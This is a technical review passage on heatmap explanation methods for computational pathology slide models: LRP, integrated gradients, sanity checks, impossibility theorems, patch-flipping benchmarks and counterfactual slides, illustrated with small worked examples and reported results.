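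However, every score depends on the baseline. For slide models, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues set all embeddings to zero, which is the usual choice, but a list of zeros may not correspond to any real tissue. The path from the baseline to the slide also passes through embeddings that the encoder may never produce. The method is also slower because it computes the gradient at many points along the path.

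### Passing relevance back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) dates from 2015. It treats the output as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. Those units divide their shares in the same way, and so on down to the input. The basic version, the epsilon rule, gives unit *i* the relevance

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ [*v*ᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ / (*ε* + Σₘ *v*ₘ *w*ₘⱼ)] · *R*ⱼ

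Here *v*ᵢ is the value of unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to unit *j* in the layer above, and *ε* is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero.

A small invented network shows the procedure. It has inputs *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 3

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂) = 4

*y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ = 2

With *ε* set to 0 for simplicity, the output's relevance of 2 is split into 6 for *h*₁ and −4 for *h*₂, which are their contributions to the output. The value of *h*₁ is 3, made up of 4 from *x*₁ and −1 from *x*₂, so *x*₁ receives 4/3 of *h*₁'s relevance, which is 8, and *x*₂ receives −1/3 of it, which is −2. The value of *h*₂ came equally from both inputs, so each receives half of −4, which is −2.

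| Relevance passed down | To *x*₁ | To *x*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From *h*₁ | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| From *h*₂ | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | −4 | 2 |

The total is 2 at every layer, so relevance is conserved. With *ε* = 0.1, the inputs would get 5.51 and −3.70, which add up to only 1.81 because the epsilon term absorbs a little relevance at each step. In practice, *ε* is usually tiny.

The gradients of this network are 3 and −4, so gradient × input also gives 6 and −4. The two methods agree in any network of this kind without added constants, as long as *ε* is negligible. Constants can also absorb relevance. In the saturated function above, the whole output of 1 comes from a constant, so the epsilon rule, like the gradient, gives *x* no relevance.

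Relevance also doesn't have to equal the effect of removing an input. Setting *x*₂ to 0 raises the output from 2 to 6, which matches its relevance of −4. But setting *x*₁ to 0 lowers the output by 4, although its relevance is 6, because *h*₁ can't go below zero.

### LRP for slide models

*xMIL* adapts LRP to attention and transformer aggregators. The difficulty is the attention step, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the patches. The paper adopts a rule that treats the attention weights as constants on the way back. Entry *i* of the slide embedding, *z*ᵢ, then passes its relevance to the patches according to their share in the weighted average:

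*R*(*x*ₖᵢ) = *R*(*z*ᵢ) · *a*ₖ *x*ₖᵢ / *z*ᵢ

A patch's score is the sum of its entries. In the three-patch model, each score is again the patch's weight times its evidence, and the scores sum to the output. LRP also works when the head has hidden layers. In a transformer, the rule applies at every attention layer, and a similar rule treats the standard deviation in each normalisation step as a constant. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues extended the approach to Mamba aggregators by holding several gates constant.

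Holding the weights constant leaves out the fact that more attention to one patch means less for the others. LRP scores, like the contributions in additive MIL, therefore divide up the model's output for the given slide and do not predict its output for an altered one.

A negative LRP score means that the patch counted against the class being explained. It doesn't mean that the tissue is benign or that the model didn't use it. If a model has a separate score for each class, the map for "ER-negative" may not be the exact reverse of the map for "ER-positive".

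*xMIL* illustrates the use of the sign with a head and neck tumour that was positive for human papillomavirus (HPV) but the model called negative. The map was red at the tumour border, where a pathologist found many lymphocytes, a known but not universal indicator of the infection. Inside the tumour it was mostly blue. The model had detected evidence of HPV but stronger evidence against it. When the researchers ran each patch through the model on its own, every one scored between 0.95 and 0.97, but the whole slide scored close to 0. The prediction must therefore have depended on the combination of patches.

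By *xMIL*'s own definition, irrelevant tissue should score about zero, and blue should mark evidence against HPV infection. But another of its maps shows mucous glands in blue on a correctly classified HPV-positive slide, and the paper counts this as correct because the glands have nothing to do with HPV. The researchers also clipped extreme scores before colouring the maps, so the few most influential patches may look no stronger than many others.

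Tests on sets of digits support the method. In the four-class task with 8s and 9s that Chraki and colleagues also used, the researchers measured how well each map ranked supporting digits highest and refuting digits lowest. Random scores gave an average AUPRC of 0.31. On a plain attention model, gradient × input reached 0.72, integrated gradients 0.88 and LRP 0.91. On a transformer, they reached 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. Gradient × input lost most of its advantage over random scores on the more complex model, as would be expected if its gradients were noisier. LRP scored highest in five of the six combinations of task and model that included all three methods, and integrated gradients scored highest in the other. The researchers were testing their own method on simple images, but their removal tests on real slides also favoured LRP.

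### Patch maps and pixel maps

A patch map traces the output back only as far as each patch's embedding, so it can't distinguish between the cells within a patch. The patches that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used are 256 pixels, or about 0.13 millimetres, wide enough to hold many cells. The two models described earlier, one predicting ER status from nuclei and the other from lymphocytes, might therefore give the same patch map wherever the two are close together.

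Making a pixel map requires tracing relevance further back, through the encoder, to divide each patch's score among its pixels. As long as relevance is conserved, the pixel scores in a patch add up to the patch's own score, so a patch map doesn't require this step. *xMIL* reports that researchers have used LRP in this way on images of single blood cells. LRP was also used to produce a set of molecular heatmaps of breast cancer in 2021. Grad-CAM maps are between patch and pixel maps in detail, with scores for several positions per image but not for every pixel.

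More detail does not make a map more faithful. To produce a pixel map, relevance has to pass back through many more layers, each with its own propagation rule, and the sharp outlines of cells can make even a poor map look convincing.

### Higher than what?

A classification map explains the score of a class, but when a model outputs a continuous number, it is less obvious what the map should explain. One example is the score for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), a fault in the repair of broken DNA. The score may identify patients who could benefit from drugs called PARP inhibitors, and its clinical cutoff is 42. If a model predicts 35 for a tumour, the score is high compared with zero, so the patch scores must add up to a positive number. But 35 is below the cutoff, and a doctor would want to see which tissue kept it there.

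Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues therefore follow an earlier proposal to choose a reference value and train the model to predict the difference from it. With the cutoff of 42 as the reference, the tumour above would have a target of −7, and blue patches would be those that lower its score relative to the cutoff. Subtracting 42 from the output of a finished model would not change a gradient map, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Retraining solves this, but the map then explains the retrained model, not necessarily the one a hospital already has.

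Readers need to know the reference score to interpret the red and blue in a map, because it determines what the map explains. If the reference were the median score of the training slides, the map would show why the model scored a tumour differently from a typical one. For the gene *AURKA*, the researchers used the raw expression values, with an implied reference of zero, so those maps show what made the model predict any expression at all.

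Survival maps show why the predicted risk is higher or lower than it would be if the patient had a 50% chance of the event in every time interval. This reference is built into the model. The prediction head computes a number for each interval, called a logit, and converts it into the hazard *h*. A logit of 0 corresponds to a hazard of 0.5. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues start LRP by multiplying each logit by the gradient of the risk score with respect to it, so the map explains the risk relative to logits of 0.

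In the earlier example, hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give the three intervals starting relevances of −0.44, −0.30 and 0. The last interval is the most dangerous for the patient, but it adds nothing to the map because its hazard equals the reference of 0.5. Few doctors would choose to compare a patient with this reference rather than with other patients. If most patients in a study have hazards far below 0.5, someone with twice the average risk could still have a mostly blue map, because blue only means that the tissue lowers the risk relative to 0.5 per interval.

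### Maps that survive a ruined model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on the model at all. They took trained image classifiers, including one for everyday photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they compared the new map with the original. A map that hardly changes after all the learned weights are replaced can't explain what the model learned.

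Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as more of the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, gave nearly the same maps throughout, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation still outlined a bird in a photograph when the whole network was random.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients produced maps that still visibly showed the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs became scrambled, and the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input survives even if the gradient is meaningless, and a map that shows only the strength of each score would hide the failure.

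In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new models until the models had memorised more than 95% of these labels. The models did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, even though the model had learned no real connection between digits and labels.

Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. On a stained slide, an edge detector would outline nuclei and the borders of glands. Pathologists look at the same structures, so a pixel map of this kind could easily seem plausible. A patch map doesn't trace outlines, but gradient × input could still favour patches with large embedding entries, whatever the model had learned about them.

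### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a mathematical reason why many methods with modified backpropagation rules, including several versions of LRP, fail such tests. The clearest case is a rule that passes relevance back only along positive contributions. Each step back through a layer then multiplies the relevances by a matrix of non-negative numbers, and a long chain of such multiplications tends to give the same pattern whatever the starting point.

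Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit below it on the same side and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. Starting on the right gives the same numbers in reverse. If the two starting points stand for two classes, their maps are almost identical after three layers.

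Sixt and colleagues found the same thing in a real network. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. A common setting of LRP that lets through some negative relevance also failed. Giving negative relevance more weight avoided the problem but made the maps noisy. The only modified method to pass was DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

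The epsilon rule keeps negative contributions, and Sixt and colleagues classify its basic form as a gradient method without this flaw. *xMIL* uses the epsilon rule for linear layers and traces relevance through only a few layers, so the criticism does not directly apply to its maps. It would apply to a pixel map traced through a deep convolutional encoder with a positive-only rule. One can check any slide model for the problem by comparing its maps for two classes, such as luminal A and basal-like.

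*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a newer explanation, arguing that these methods show the input information used in a decision and do not score the inputs. If so, reading their values as amounts of evidence is a mistake.

### The case against ranking methods by randomisation

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended some of the methods that had failed. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. They pointed out that two kinds of test give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly in tests that randomise the model. But when the researchers blurred the image regions that each map ranked highest, these methods found the regions that mattered to the output better than the gradient, gradient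 × input or integrated gradients did.

They gave two main reasons for the contradiction. One is that noisy maps score well on randomisation tests. A common measure of similarity between maps is lowest when the maps are unrelated, so a method that produced random dots would score very well. Gradient maps in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they pass.

The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. If two groups have the same number of units but one has values at least five times as large, then by their theorem the chance that the weaker group contributes more under random weights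 is about 6% or less. In one network with connections that skip a layer, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were still clearly correlated, so the map could be expected to stay similar.

Other work also suggests that the results depend on how one runs the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

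Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change if the model does. They conclude that randomisation can be used as a pass-or-fail test but not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it also limits what passing can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly under randomisation and takes this as a sign that they show what the model uses, but a noisy map would have changed just as much.

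But the reply does not address all of the criticism. Sixt and colleagues made their cat and dog maps with an intact, trained network, so neither the similarity measure nor leftover structure in a randomised model can explain them. A method that gives the same map for two classes fails if the task is to tell them apart, even if it finds the important regions of the image well.

In slide models, the frozen encoder acts as the lower layers. Even if a researcher randomised the whole aggregator and head, the embeddings would still separate tumour from fat. We should therefore expect some similarity between the maps from the trained and randomised models, and a researcher would need to compare signed scores and several random versions of the model before calling a method insensitive.

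### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated gradients appeals to many users because of its mathematical guarantees. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that these guarantees do not help users work out how the output would respond if a feature changed, which is often what they want to know. The result covers every method that is both complete and linear in a specific sense. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, both meet these conditions. Ghasemi and colleagues found that SHAP was the most widely used method in their breast cancer studies, mainly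 for models built from decision trees.

Three functions of one feature show the problem. All have the value 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and the value 1 at *x* = 2:

- The saturated function from before is flat at *x* = 2.
- The function *x*/2 is rising there.
- A function that climbs to 2 at *x* = 1 and then drops in a straight line to 1 is falling there.

Because of completeness, the score must be 1 in all three cases, so a user who sees only the score can't tell whether a little more of the feature would leave the output unchanged, raise it or lower it. The user can tell from the ordinary gradient, which is 0, 0.5 and −1 respectively.

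Bilodeau and colleagues show that this problem extends beyond small examples. Any model class rich enough to include such bends, as ordinary neural networks are, contains models that have the same scores but behave differently near the input. No rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to tell these models apart better than random guessing. This holds both for deciding whether a feature should go up or down and for deciding whether the model is sensitive to a feature it ought to ignore. A score of zero therefore does not prove that the model ignores the feature.

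The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so the scores may still be useful for a particular trained model. Integrated gradients is among the more faithful methods when researchers remove patches from real slides. The theorem does not apply to linear models or, for the plain gradient, to very small changes. It does not automatically cover LRP, because LRP scores need not be complete. For example, the epsilon rule gave the saturated feature 0, whereas completeness requires 1. But falling outside the theorem is not evidence that a method is reliable.

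*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, showing that scoring features individually fails even for very simple functions if a group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. This may suit slides better than one score per patch, because neighbouring patches of a tumour often look alike.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs and comparing the outputs. This more direct approach is fairly easy with slide models, because they accept any number of patches and a researcher can leave some out.

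## Patch flipping: ranking heatmap methods by their effect on the output

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues developed a heatmap test based on leaving patches out and used it to compare six methods. The test, patch flipping, is named after pixel flipping, an older test for ordinary image classifiers that hides the pixels a map ranks highest and records how the output changes.

### Removing patches in both directions

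The software sorts the patches by their heatmap scores and divides them into 100 groups of about equal size. It removes one group at a time, runs the aggregator and head on the remaining patches, and records the output. It does this twice, starting once with the patches ranked most relevant and once with those ranked least relevant. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly in the first run and stay high for a long time in the second.

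Let *X*ₘ be the slide after the removal of *m* groups, and *f* the model's output. The area under each perturbation curve (AUPC) is

AUPC = (1/100) · Σₘ *f*(*X*ₘ), for *m* = 0 to 100

The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the area between the two curves:

SRG = AUPC(least relevant first) − AUPC(most relevant first)

A higher SRG means a more faithful map. A random order has an expected SRG of zero, because reversing it gives another random order.

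In an invented example, a model averages the evidence in four patches, with values of 8, 2, 0 and −2. The whole slide scores 2, and an empty slide scores 0. With four patches, each is its own group and the sum is divided by 4. A correct map ranks the patches 8, 2, 0, −2 from most to least relevant, while a bad map ranks them 0, −2, 8, 2.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
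| Correct map, most relevant first | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Correct map, least relevant first | 2 | 3.33 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 4.58 |
| Bad map, most relevant first | 2 | 2.67 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2.92 |
| Bad map, least relevant first | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The correct map has an SRG of 4.58 − (−0.25) = 4.83, and the bad map has an SRG of 0.75 − 2.92 = −2.17. The bad map does worse than a random order would on average, because removing its "most relevant" patches raises the output.

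Both curves start with the whole slide and end with an empty one, so the model's outputs at those two points cancel out. This helps because a model has no natural output for an empty slide (the researchers feed it zeros). The SRG is in the units of the output, which may be a probability, a gene's expression or a risk score, so SRGs are comparable between maps of the same model but not between maps from different tasks.

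The measure comes from *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024), which found that tests contradict each other when they remove image regions in only one direction, either most relevant first or least relevant first. The paper compared three heatmap methods on image classifiers, testing each direction separately and filling the gaps with either parts of a training image or content from an image generator. Integrated gradients ranked first in two of these four set-ups and last in the other two. Combining both directions gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding image regions.

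### Scoring each patch on its own

One of the six methods, called Single, is also based on removal. It runs the model on a slide containing only patch *k* and uses the output as the patch's score:

*ε*ₖ = *f*({*x*ₖ})

In the earlier three-patch example, these scores are the evidence in each patch: 0.1 for A, 3 for B and −2 for C. Ranking the patches by these scores gives an SRG of 2.09, compared with 0.47 by attention weight.

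Early, Evers and Ramchurn proposed Single in 2022 along with two methods that need more computation. The first removes one patch at a time and measures the change in output, which means running the model on almost the whole slide thousands of times. The second tries many combinations of patches, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of patches. Slides often have more than 10,000 patches, so Single is the only practical method of the three.

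Single has two weaknesses. It gives a patch the same score whatever else is on the slide, and its scores often have no natural zero, so a low score can mean either that the tissue is irrelevant or that it counts against the prediction. LRP separates these two cases.

### Sixty settings

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested the methods on ten tasks:

- **Classification:** metastases in lymph nodes (CAMELYON16), the two main subtypes of non-small cell lung cancer, HPV infection in head and neck cancer, and *TP53* mutations in lung cancer.
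- **Regression:** the homologous recombination deficiency (HRD) score and *AURKA* expression, both in breast cancer.
- **Survival:** breast, kidney, brain and colorectal cancer.

For each task they trained models with two encoders (UNI2 and Virchow2) and three aggregators (attention, transformer and Mamba), for 60 settings in total. In each setting they made heatmaps of the test slides using attention, squared gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and Single, and added a random ranking as a baseline.

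They then ranked the seven maps of each slide by SRG, from 1 for the highest to 7 for the lowest. Across all settings, the mean rank was 1.8 for Single, 2.1 for LRP and 2.8 for integrated gradients. The other three methods had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9.

The researchers also compared the methods in pairs, using an effect size based on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Single, LRP and integrated gradients beat the others with strong effects, while the differences among these three were weak to moderate. The random ranking always fell into the lower group, together with attention, squared gradients and gradient × input. The mean rank and this effect size measure how consistently one method beats another, but not by how much. A method with a slightly higher SRG than another on every slide would get the largest possible effect size.

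The best method depended mainly on the aggregator. Single did best with attention and Mamba aggregators, and LRP did best with transformers. The choice of encoder made little difference. Single and LRP were about equal in classification tasks, but Single did best in regression and survival tasks.

Attention came closest to the better methods in classification, especially in finding metastases. For one of the CAMELYON16 attention models, SRG did not differ significantly between attention, both simple gradient methods and integrated gradients. The result was similar for one of the Mamba models. The researchers suggest that simple methods may be good enough for simple tasks and models. In metastasis detection, the patches that get the most attention are also likely to support a positive result, so it matters less that attention has no sign.

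Two of the researchers, Frederick Klauschen and Klaus-Robert Müller, declared that they had co-founded Aignostics, which develops AI for pathology, and a third, Jonas Dippel, works there. The team also had a reason to favor LRP, because its leading members had adapted it to slide models. But Single ranked above LRP overall, which makes it less likely that this biased the ranking.

### The breast cancer results

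Both regression tasks use breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. One predicts HRD scores for 1,026 cases, and the other predicts *AURKA* expression for 1,081 patients. Across the 12 regression settings, Single beat LRP and integrated gradients on average, with moderate to strong effects.

The paper describes one HRD model in detail, an attention model with the UNI2 encoder. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the measured scores. Single, LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input had a much higher SRG than the random ranking on almost every slide. Attention and squared gradients often did no better than random. Single had a mean rank of 1.5 and LRP 2.1, but the effect size for the difference was negligible.

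On one slide, this model predicted an HRD score 1.79 above the clinical cutoff of 42, and the measured score was 2 above it. Single and LRP highlighted the same parts of the tumour as evidence for a score above the cutoff. LRP also marked a smaller area as evidence for a lower score and showed most of the remaining tissue as irrelevant. The attention map could not show which tissue raised the predicted score and which lowered it, but it highlighted broadly similar structures, so a pathologist comparing the maps by eye might have considered it just as good.

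For *AURKA*, the rank correlation between predicted and measured expression was 0.65 to 0.69, depending on the model. These models are accurate enough to make their maps worth studying, although they leave some of the variation in expression unexplained.

Breast cancer survival was harder to predict. The C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model puts in the right order, was only 0.58 to 0.65, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Across the four cancers, Single did slightly better than LRP and moderately better than integrated gradients in the survival tasks. A faithful map of a breast survival model shows how the model reaches its predictions, but many of those predictions are wrong, so doctors cannot rely on the map to decide which tissue is dangerous.

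### The 2024 forerunner

*xMIL* had already tested five of the six methods (all but squared gradients) on the same four classification tasks, with an older encoder and without Mamba. It removed patches only in order from most to least relevant, and included only slides that the model had classified correctly. The table gives the average area under the curve for two of the tasks. A lower number means a more faithful map.

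| Method | CAMELYON16, attention model | *TP53*, attention model | CAMELYON16, transformer | *TP53*, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gradient × input | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Single | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

LRP did best in all eight combinations of task and model. Its lead was largest for the *TP53* transformer, where Single did worse than attention. This agrees with the 2026 finding that LRP suits transformers best.

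The two studies agree less about attention. According to *xMIL*, attention maps were unfaithful outside the simple task of finding metastases. But for *TP53* they clearly beat the random ranking with both models, so they contained some information about what the models used. Attention maps did not differ significantly from the random ranking for predicting HPV infection.

Integrated gradients did worse than random for the *TP53* transformer, yet it was among the three best methods in 2026. The encoder, the transformer and the scoring method had all changed, so the reason is unclear. Anyone using integrated gradients on a transformer should test it on that model first.

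### Are shrunken slides familiar to the model?

Removal tests have a well-known weakness. Blacking out part of an image may change the model's output because the model wasn't trained on such images, rather than because the hidden part mattered. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) counts this among the most serious flaws of pixel flipping.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) showed in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the method of removing patches can matter for medical images. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and compared ways of removing image patches. Replacing patches with black hid almost all the difference between good maps and random ones. All the maps they tested scored between 0.346 and 0.358 (lower is better), and a random ranking scored 0.355. When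 they instead blocked the patches inside the transformer's attention calculation, the best maps scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that slide models don't have this problem because they accept any number of patches. This is partly true. Their models trained on random samples of 2,048 patches per slide. The slides in *xMIL* had an average of 10,454 patches, so removing 80% of the patches from an average slide leaves about as many as in a training sample.

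Removing patches at random seems to change predictions little in most cases. In *CHARTER*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a prediction changes when the model receives only 1,024 patches of a slide. With randomly chosen patches, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.02 to 0.03 for *TP53* mutations in lung cancer and by less than 0.02 for two other tasks. When they instead kept the patches with the largest embeddings, the change for *TP53* was 0.16 to 0.23. The number of patches was the same, so the difference must come from which tissue remained.

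Patch flipping removes tissue selectively, which can create slides unlike any in training. For example, removing the most relevant patches from a breast cancer slide may leave only fat and connective tissue, whereas every training slide contained tumour. The model's ER prediction for such a slide has no clear meaning.

The CAMELYON16 results suggest that this happens in practice. Of the 400 slides, 240 have no metastases. Removing patches from a tumour-free slide can't add a tumour, so a model that handled shrunken slides well should stay confident that the slide has none. If the test slides had a similar mix and the model had stayed fully confident on all the tumour-free ones, the average area could not have been below 0.6. LRP's average with the transformer was 0.29, so the model must have lost confidence on many tumour-free slides once the tissue that looked most clearly normal was removed.

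Patch flipping can produce collections of tissue that no patient has, so a large SRG may partly reflect how a model behaves on such inputs. This does not invalidate the comparison between methods, since all the maps of a model are tested in the same way. LRP correctly found the patches that kept the output from changing. The end of each curve is the least reliable part, because the last 1% of an average slide is only about 100 patches.

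Single relies even more on unfamiliar inputs, since it always runs the model on one patch at a time. On the misclassified HPV-positive slide described earlier, every patch had a high score on its own, while the whole slide scored close to 0. *xMIL* reports this pattern for several slides and suggests that single patches may not be informative for that task.

### Redundant and interacting patches

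Patch flipping can also penalise a map for describing the model's calculation correctly. Suppose a model's output is the highest evidence found in any patch. A slide has ten patches, two with evidence of 1 and eight with evidence of 0, and the model takes its output from the first of the two. A map that gives all the credit to this patch is correct, but removing the patch leaves the output at 1 because the model then uses the second.

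If this map ranks the remaining nine patches in random order, its SRG is 0.4 on average. A map that ranks both informative patches at the top gets 0.8. The SRG therefore favours maps that show all the tissue the model *could* use for the prediction over maps that show only the tissue it did use. The second map is probably more helpful to a doctor, but it does not show which of the two patches the model used this time.

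Real slides are often redundant in this way. Li and Su found that most of the breast slides they searched had at least two separate groups of patches that could each preserve the prediction. In *xMIL*, the curves for random removal also stayed high, averaging 0.84 to 1.00, so the models usually needed only a small part of the slide.

Patch flipping also doesn't show when two patches produce the prediction only together, because removing either one is enough to destroy it. None of the six maps shows this either, since each gives one number per patch. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues acknowledge this limit of both the explanations and the evaluation.

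The digit experiments in *xMIL* show how much Single loses by ignoring context. In one task, a set was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 4 mattered only if there was also a 3. Single did slightly worse than LRP, with an average AUPRC of 0.73 versus 0.77 on the attention model and 0.77 versus 0.81 on the transformer.

### Does the test favour methods like itself?

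Patch flipping and Single both run the model on part of a slide, which may give Single an unfair advantage. In the four-patch example, ranking the patches by evidence produces the highest possible SRG, and Single's scores are exactly this evidence. More generally, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that one could search for the removal order that gives the best test score. This order would itself be a valid explanation, closely related to maps made by hiding parts of the image. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) similarly argues that faithfulness measures can themselves count as explanation methods.

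The digit experiments give some support to this suspicion. Their correct answers came from a known rule, not from removing anything, and LRP beat Single in all six combinations of task and model. But the images were simple, and a preference for removal-based methods can't explain the benchmark's main result, because LRP and integrated gradients did far better than attention without removing patches. LRP also beat Single on transformers. The small overall difference between Single and LRP is therefore weak evidence about which is better, but their large lead over attention is much stronger evidence that both outperform it.

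Part of that lead may come from information that attention maps were never meant to contain. Single, LRP and integrated gradients explain a particular output and can rank evidence for it above evidence against it. Poolpol and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by averaging the class-specific maps over the three classes, which removed information about which class the tissue supported. Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and the score of a method that combines gradients with attention rollout worsened from 0.336 to 0.409. An ordinary attention map scored 0.407, so without class information the two best methods were no better than attention. However, the MRI model was right only 57% of the time, and averaging may have damaged the maps in other ways.

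Attention may therefore be better than its SRG suggests at showing which tissue a model uses at all. This only partly defends attention, because most people who look at a heatmap of ER status want to know which tissue made the model predict "positive".

A high SRG also doesn't mean that the highlighted tissue contains information about the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* shows this with features that are unrelated to the label but help the model to correct another feature. Suppose a model measures how dark the tumour nuclei are and uses normal tissue to correct for differences in staining. Removing the normal tissue would change the output, so patch flipping would rank it as important. This correctly describes the model, but the normal tissue contains no information about the tumour's receptors.

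*Beyond accuracy* (Keshvarikhojasteh, Aubreville and colleagues, 2025) compares heatmaps with a pathologist's outline of the tumour instead of removing patches, and treats good overlap as a sign that a model is reliable. On CAMELYON16, the highest overlap (AUPRC 0.78) came from a model that averages the predictions for single patches, but this model could barely tell slides with tumour from those without (AUROC 0.58). Another model had an AUPRC of 0.20 with one map and 0.55 with another. Overlap depends on both the model and the map, so a low value could be due to either. Patch flipping avoids this problem by comparing different maps of the same model.

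### Which prediction should the map explain?

*CHARTER* examines a related kind of test, which checks whether a small set of patches is enough to reproduce a prediction. Some methods choose this set in two steps, first reducing the slide to a pool of candidates and then picking the final patches from the pool. The model's prediction for the pool may differ from its prediction for the whole slide, so a researcher has to decide which prediction the final patches should reproduce.

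Jung and colleagues compared pools of 1,024 patches chosen either at random or for having the largest embeddings. They then drew 32 patches at random from each pool. They counted the test as a success if the prediction from these patches had the same class as the reference prediction and a probability within 0.05 of the reference probability.

For *TP53* mutations with an attention model, the random pool succeeded 18.8 percentage points more often than the other pool when the reference was the whole-slide prediction. When the reference was each pool's own prediction, the other pool succeeded 19.4 points more often. The 32 patches and the model's output for them were the same in both comparisons. The second comparison counted agreement with the pool's own prediction as success, even if that prediction already differed from the whole-slide prediction.

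Of 15 such comparisons, four clearly reversed, two kept the same winner and nine were too close to call. The number of reversals ranged from six, when a difference of any size counted, to two under the strictest rule. The researchers repeated four of the comparisons using the models' own attention-like scores to pick the final patches, and none reversed.

It also doesn't overturn the ranking of the six heatmap methods, because every patch-flipping curve starts from the same reference, the prediction for the whole slide. The problem would arise if part of each slide were discarded before the maps were made, perhaps to save computing time, and different methods kept different patches. *xMIL* avoided this by excluding every slide with more than 24,000 patches, about 6% of the total. Jung and colleagues recommend that researchers state which prediction they want to explain and report how much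 any filtering changes it. For a model used in patient care, this should normally be the prediction for the whole slide, since that is the one the doctor receives.

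## Counterfactual slides: testing which tissue a prediction needs

Patch flipping removes patches in the order a heatmap ranks them, so it tests the heatmap. If a researcher instead chooses patches by what they contain, such as tumour or fat, removing them tests the model directly. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a toolkit for this called HIPPO. It makes counterfactual slides by removing chosen patches from a real slide, or adding patches from another one, and compares the model's output before and after.

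Some of these slides have an obvious correct answer. A model should classify a lymph node slide as negative after its tumour is removed, and a normal slide as positive after tumour is added. HIPPO can therefore reveal errors that the original test slides would not.

### Removing and adding patches

Because an attention aggregator scores each patch separately before averaging, the order of the patches doesn't matter. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the patches of CAMELYON16 slides, which left the outputs unchanged. For such a model, a slide is an unordered set *P* of any size, so a researcher can take patches out or put others in without having to fill a gap. If *R* is the group of patches removed and *A* the group added, their effects are

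removal: *f*(*P*) − *f*(*P* without *R*)

addition: *f*(*P* with *A*) − *f*(*P*)

In both cases, a positive effect means the patches raise the output. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues call the altered sets valid inputs, but as in patch flipping, these sets may combine tissue in ways unlike anything in the training slides.

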